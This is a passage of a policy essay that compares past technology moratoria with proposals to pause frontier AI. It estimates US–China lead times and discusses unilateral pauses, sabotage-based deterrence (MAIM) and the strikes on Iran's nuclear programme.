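The instruments also could not detect preparations. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, estimated that the Soviet Union had been organising the series since the spring and had begun a heavy build-up in the far north in July, according to a meeting record in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Design work had obviously continued since 1958. American officials had also discussed resuming tests, in confidence, in May 1961.

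American designers had also kept working. Time's *The Atom* reported that the laboratories had developed some 30 weapons during the moratorium and were anxious to test them. But the country had let its ability to run tests decline, and the Livermore laboratory's test staff had shrunk from 350 people to about 150. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962. The government assembled 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships for them. The scientific director told Time that his team was doing in four months what normally took two years.

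In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out more than 170 nuclear tests, more than in any other year. The moratorium had delayed testing while new designs accumulated, much as a pause in AI training could create an overhang.

Treaty negotiations had stalled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated its nuclear forces. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, while allowing underground tests. This narrower ban outlasted the Cold War and lasted far longer than the broader moratorium of 1958, which ended in less than three years.

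### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR is a cheap tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, and laboratories worldwide use it. If a scientist edits an embryo that becomes a child, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. Before 2018 there was no international moratorium on such heritable editing, but many countries had laws or guidelines against it, and the organisers of a 2015 scientific summit had called it irresponsible for the time being.

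In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he had tried to change to protect them from HIV. A third child was on the way. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its law. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

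A group of leading scientists responded in 2019 by proposing a global moratorium that countries could lift if they met certain conditions, but stem cell researchers disagreed about it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. A later Chinese guideline forbids using edited embryos to make babies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* reports that clinical research would be considered only once the risks were understood and there was "broad social consensus". It is hard to say how anybody would know that such a consensus existed, whereas the American flu researchers knew they were waiting for a specific policy.

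In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that within months two start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were planning research on editing human embryos. The three organisations repeated their call that November, but they have no power to stop a private company.

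Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left a university to help start another company, told Undark (2026) that in six years in the field he had seen no sign that people wanted to take it to the clinic. Then, in 2025, several companies appeared. Two leading academic researchers have also applied for patents on heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. In June 2026, after a team at Columbia University reported progress in editing embryos, the biologist Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026).

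Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want at least ten more years without heritable editing, partly because they see little medical need for it. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Scientists who copied He Jiankui would have risked prison and, if Smith and Hunt are right, gained little. This restraint may not hold at the new companies, whose investors expect a profit.

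### Technologies that people declined to pursue

These four cases are too few to show how often restraint lasts. The research group AI Impacts has looked for more. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* page defines them strictly, as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. By October 2023, the group had listed three cases it had investigated and eleven it had not, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

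AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more. No country has done it. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and environmental groups have stopped even small experiments. Their objections include the lack of evidence that it is safe, but such evidence is hard to get without experiments.

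The second is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

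Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks that social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially when regulations backed them. Regulators were also cautious because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something useful. Individual scientists can weaken a norm. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote in favour of studying geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Investors have since become interested, and in 2025 the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology.

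Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone in these cases was really tempted. Approving a vaccine a month earlier would have saved thousands of lives, but it might have earned the manufacturer little. AI companies expect to collect much more of the value they create.

### Counting what nobody built

A failed halt is often remembered for the event that ended it, such as the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 or the birth of the gene-edited twins Lulu and Nana, while a technology that people considered and dropped may leave only a memo in an archive. Maas (2022), in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, argues that this makes people underestimate how common restraint is. Few have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, or of the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up. People may also assume that an abandoned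 technology could never have worked, even if its inventors thought it promising. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says that many need much more investigation.

But some cases only look like restraint. Maas lists electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, and attributes this to a preference for cars that seemed more masculine. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, so their cancellation is weak evidence about whether people will give up something that works well. A halt can also look successful because nobody has discovered the breach, as when the Soviet Union appeared for years to have given up biological weapons.

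Recent halts are also hard to judge, because researchers have to count each one as a success until it fails. The halt on heritable human genome editing would have looked like a clear success in October 2018, a month before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

Even a perfect list of the tempting technologies that people resisted would not give a success rate, because nobody has counted how many tempting technologies there were in total. If people resisted 160, the rate would be 80% out of 200 but only 8% out of 2,000. Comparing the conditions in which restraint lasted or failed is therefore more useful than estimating how often it happens.

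### How AI compares

The entries in this table on the number of capable groups are rough judgements.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear tests | Heritable editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time without the restricted work | 7 months | 3 years 2 months, with exceptions | 2 years 10 months | Continuing, with one known breach | Weeks, inside single companies |
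| Commercial value at the time | Promising but years away | Little | None, but great military value | Uncertain | Very large |
| Capable groups | Dozens of laboratories | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Three governments, then four | Many laboratories | A few companies at the frontier, many more close behind |
| Cost of entry | Low | A high-security laboratory | A national weapons programme | Fairly low | Hundreds of millions of dollars, falling for any fixed capability |
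| Visibility | Low until publication | Low, but funders see the plans | High, except for small explosions | Low until somebody announces a birth | High for large data centres, low for research |
| Condition for resuming | Safety rules that scientists agreed on | A new federal policy | None agreed | Safety and social consensus, with nobody to judge them | None that developers share |

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies regularly slow valuable technologies, even when this means giving up large benefits. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country has tried to improve its population by genetic engineering, and this restraint did not require a treaty. Useful inventions can also stall for lack of interest. Alexander Fleming noticed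 in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose and that people make real choices about technology.

She adds an argument specific to AI. If a system would probably destroy the world, including its makers, they would gain nothing by building it and so would not be tempted to. But developers disagree about the danger. A company that thinks it can control the system still expects to gain a lot by building it, and its rivals have to plan for that.

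On the pessimistic reading, restraint lasts only where few people have much to gain by breaking it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply, many people want it, and several authorities or developers are involved. He thinks the ban on human cloning has held simply because demand is so low. The American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but people could easily copy the code. Sandberg says that none of the bans he studied was completely effective.

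The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses fit this reading fairly well, since neither required researchers to give up a profitable product. The test moratorium does too, because it collapsed when one government saw an advantage in ending it. But nuclear weapons in general fit less easily. By Maas's count, states have considered or started about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, although a bomb would have been very valuable. Some of these states had an ally's protection or faced strong foreign pressure, which reduced the value of continuing, but governments could try to create similar incentives for AI.

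How much people give up by stopping matters, but so does whether they fall behind someone else. Germany accepted higher costs when it closed its nuclear power stations, but France's decision to keep its own did not put Germany in greater danger. If one country cools the planet, others get the benefit or harm whether or not they take part, so none needs to race to do it first. But a government that stops testing weapons may become weaker if its rival continues. AI companies and governments mostly see their own situation as similar to weapons testing.

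AI also lacks several features that Maas associates with past restraint, such as a long and uncertain path to a useful result, a single institution in charge, and strong public aversion. It has had profitable uses at every stage, many developers, and hundreds of millions of users. The largest training runs still meet Sandberg's condition of needing expensive, visible equipment, which gives governments their best opportunity to copy the more successful bans. But research and smaller runs already resemble the cases that are hard to control, and more AI work will become hard to control as methods improve.

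## Stopping when rivals can continue

A company or country that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If it refuses to fall behind, the size of its lead limits how long it can stay stopped.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, meaning that at the normal pace its nearest rival would need *L* months to reach the point where the developer is now. The developer stops, and the rival carries on at a fraction *s* of the normal pace. The rival catches up after *T* months:

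*T* = *L* / *s*

With a six-month lead, the developer can stop for six months before a rival working at the normal pace catches up. If the rival slows to 70% of that pace, the developer can stop for about 8.6 months (6 / 0.7).

Slowing down uses up a lead less quickly than stopping. If the developer continues at a fraction *p* of the normal pace, the lead shrinks by only *s* − *p* each month, so *T* = *L* / (*s* − *p*). At half the normal pace, the same developer would stay ahead for 30 months.

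The 30 months measure how long the developer stays in front, not how long it takes for dangerous models to arrive, so they are a weaker argument for pacing than they seem. In month 30 both companies would be 15 months of normal progress beyond the starting point. If the developer had stopped completely, the rival would have overtaken it in the ninth month and still reached that same point in month 30. Until then, the most advanced models would have been less capable than under pacing. So if *s* is the same either way, a halt delays dangerous models at least as much as pacing does, and the case for pacing depends on how much it matters who is in front.

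### The current gaps

With American frontier companies only a few months apart, one that stopped alone would probably have two or three months.

Most estimates of the American lead over China fall between six and nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses Epoch AI's average of about seven months. Rodriguez gives six and a half in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, had a score on Epoch AI's index that an American model first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April.

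Some of these estimates probably rely on the same index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI also dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

### How fast rivals would go without a leader

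Chinese companies owe some of their progress to American ones and might slow down if the Americans stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader.

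The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It also estimates, from the few published experiments on distillation, that the Chinese laboratories can close about half of that gap by copying American models.

These figures give rough bounds for *s*. If all the American companies stopped and copying remained as easy as before, Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months, and *s* would be 1. If copying became impossible on the day of the halt, they would need about 13 months, and *s* would be 7/13, or 0.54. The real value would probably lie in between, because Chinese companies could keep copying American models already in service until they approached the frontier.

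The lower bound depends heavily on the compute estimate. Wang thinks the United States has only about seven times as much compute as China. On the same trend, that advantage would be worth about nine months rather than 13, and *s* could not fall below about 0.8.

American companies are also trying to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough for programming, the ability that matters most for automating AI research. Customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so a Chinese company can run the code to find out whether it works, then train on the successful examples.

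The trend behind the 13-month figure suggests that pacing might shorten the American lead by less than people expect. If 16 times the compute corresponds to 13 months of lead, each doubling corresponds to a little over three. American companies that gave up half their research compute would lose about three months of their lead, provided the trend holds. They could also delay public releases by six months, so Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to copy. That might protect the lead, but it would not slow progress inside the laboratories.

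*s* could also rise. If one American company stops, the customers, investors and researchers it loses may speed up its competitors. This is less likely to help Chinese companies, because much of the lost business would presumably go to other American suppliers or simply disappear. But the Chinese government might spend more on AI because it sees a chance to overtake. It might instead take the halt as a sign that the danger is real. Calculating *s* therefore requires a guess about how the Chinese government would react.

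| Who stops | *L* (months) | *s* | Months until a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company, whose staff and customers move to rivals | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All American companies, while copying continues | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| All American companies, with no copying | 7 | 0.54 | 13 |
| The same, with two months of unreleased progress | 9 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Everyone except a secret project | 7 | 0.1 | 70 |

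The values of *s* in the first and last rows are only illustrations.

A larger lead might not make American officials more willing to stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the size of the lead matters less than the fear of losing, which people can always justify by pointing to another Chinese strength. If she is right, better estimates of *L* and *s* will persuade fewer people than hoped.

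### Whether to use the lead for a halt

Amodei gives three reasons for describing a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would not.

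Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so he now wants an extra year or two. Yet he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On the figures above, the United States could gain about a year at most on its own, and two years would require China to slow down too. Amodei hopes to extend the lead with export controls, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also wants coordination with China. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic warns that if China overtakes, authoritarian governments could set the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression.

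The AI Futures Project agrees that the American lead is too short, but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States will probably need an international agreement. The group would have the United States pause its research first, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

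If China ignored the opening pause, the United States would lose at most about a month of its lead for each month it paused. That is a limited loss in exchange for finding out whether a deal is possible. But the negotiations could easily outlast a seven-month lead, and China would gain by prolonging them.

MIRI wants the United States and China to halt together, under the inspections described in its draft treaty. Such an agreement works by pushing *s* in the formula towards zero. A secret project at a tenth of the normal pace would need almost six years to close a seven-month gap, so MIRI's plan depends much more on detecting cheating than on who is ahead when the halt starts.

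People who fear AI disagree about what a careful company should do if no such agreement is reached. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes relying on a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As a fallback, he wants the most safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible and then pause together for the length of their joint lead. They would use that time to study alignment with models close to superintelligence, and release their own just before a less careful competitor overtook them.

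Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this plan is almost the same in practice as racing, since the careful companies must first build the dangerous system as fast as they can. The objection is strong because the companies' efforts to get ahead also shorten the time available to everyone else, and the plan depends on them stopping voluntarily when continuing is most profitable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

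The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a lead lets a company be cautious. If the leaders stopped, he says, trailing companies would catch up, and companies with smaller leads would take greater risks. Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which makes stopping seem less urgent. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

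Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise. A company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and resume if others did not follow its example. A company with a three-month lead could pause for a month and still be about two months ahead if nobody followed. This answers much of Decker's objection, since the company does not have to give up its whole lead. However, competitors that know the pause is conditional may wait for it to end. Irving admits that it could be hard to tell whether the pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

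Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, favours slowing down now partly so that companies and governments can slow down more sharply later. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He was speaking for himself, not the foundation.

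### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should stop trying to control who has advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They do not think policy should be based on the prospect of a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence.

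Narayanan and Kapoor object to what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. Such rules are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. To the extent that the rules work, they concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if one fails or loses its model. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where an attack would do harm. For example, an email service can block a fraudulent message without knowing which model wrote it, and a software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

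Resilience is the only approach here that still works after the weights, methods and people have spread, and it also protects against human attackers. But it works best when an attack does limited damage and the victims can learn from it, and it would be little help against an attack that nobody survived. It also takes time to build. Hospitals and water companies need years to replace old systems, whereas hacking abilities improved greatly within months in 2026. Even an imperfect pause could give them some of that time, so a government can pursue both a pause and resilience.

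### What Congress and the two governments support

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

Congress could lift the pause by passing the regulations, so the United States would control how long it lasted. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. If they caught up in seven to 13 months, Congress would be under great pressure to lift the pause, whether or not the regulations were good. The permanent ban would be harder to apply, because officials would have to judge before a training run whether the resulting model would surpass human abilities. Supporters of the ban can answer that somebody has to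 go first, and that an American ban would make an offer to China more credible.

Companies have given Congress less help than their essays suggest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to campaign for stricter rules.

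The Trump administration describes AI as a race and titled its main AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep the American lead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* replays remarks by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said that the country cannot lose an AI arms race with China. But the same government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June, so it does not oppose every limit on a particular model.

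China's government also wants to lead in AI, and its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 the government published a plan for international AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. It often speaks about safety and human control, but it also wants poorer countries to have wider access to the technology and objects to American limits on chip sales. It has not endorsed a halt either.

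In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed the step. The Express Tribune reported that month that China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the United States called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The channel could prevent an accident from becoming a war, but it does not commit either side to slowing down.

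A worldwide halt would also require concessions from both China and the United States. It would preserve the current ranking, so China would have to accept second place indefinitely, and the United States would have to give up its best chance of extending its lead. Both would gain if they believed that winning the race might kill them, but neither government's public position yet includes that belief.

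### Stopping a rival by threatening sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop may try to force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this threat and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply.

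Their argument starts with a country that sees its rival approaching superintelligence. Losing control of the system would endanger everyone, while keeping control might let the rival dominate everyone else. The threatened country therefore has good reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome it expects. If every government knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for superintelligence.

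The sabotage could range from hackers secretly spoiling a training run to missiles hitting a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are fairly easy to damage and that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms.

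Critics doubt that governments could observe rivals' AI projects well enough to deter them from building superintelligence, an objection the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised in 2025. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but an AI breakthrough could be a new training method known to only a few people. A government might miss it, or attack a harmless project by mistake.

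A deeper weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that waiting is riskier under MAIM. Nuclear powers can wait because they could still retaliate with missiles that survived a first strike. A government that waits too long to sabotage a rival's AI project may find that the rival already has a system that can prevent sabotage. AI also improves gradually, with no obvious point at which sabotage becomes justified, so each side has a reason to act early. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised concerns about the theory's effect on stability soon after it appeared. Defenders can reply that Cold War deterrence also survived vague red lines and false alarms, though sometimes narrowly.

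Successful sabotage may not stop a rival's project for long, because copies of the weights and the staff's skills could survive it. The threat of sabotage may still deter a government that fears losing billions of dollars' worth of equipment. If deterrence fails, sabotage gains the attacker only the time its rival needs to rebuild.

### Iran

No government is known to have bombed a rival's AI laboratory, but Israel and the United States have tried for years to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the two countries, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months. Assassins killed at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons research,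 in 2020. After an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, closer than ever to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

A negotiated agreement had achieved more for a time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

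Israel began a much larger attack on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined it and bombed Natanz, the underground plant at Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to its own officials. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but official estimates of how long they had delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. An early American intelligence report put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

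The strikes did not remove the most important material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The stock would fit in a few vehicles. Grossi said that nobody could undo Iran's knowledge. The deaths of fourteen scientists were a serious loss, but Iran had been training nuclear specialists for decades.

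Inspectors could see much less after the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants. A new inspection agreement, reached in September, soon collapsed in a dispute over sanctions. By November the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium, meaning it could no longer account for the material from one inspection to the next.

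The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first American strikes, and started a wider war in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March Grossi said that a little over 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% had been in tunnels at Isfahan at the last inspection and was probably still there. American intelligence judged that month that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since June 2025. The first strikes had stopped enrichment for at least eight months, if that judgment was correct, but had not persuaded the attackers that the danger was over.

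Some forced halts have lasted longer. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and lacked much of the industry that Iran had developed at home.

An AI project would be easier to damage than Iran's nuclear programme in one important way, because Iran made its own centrifuges and most countries cannot make advanced AI chips. If an attack destroyed a country's data centres and suppliers refused to replace the chips, the country might lose years. China makes some chips itself and would recover sooner. But a model's weights would be harder to destroy than Iran's uranium, because copies could be in many places.

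Iran was also much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, could start a war between two nuclear powers. Even a limited attack would probably end any existing inspections. The attacker would then know how many buildings it had destroyed but would have to guess how many chips and copies were left and how soon its rival could start again.
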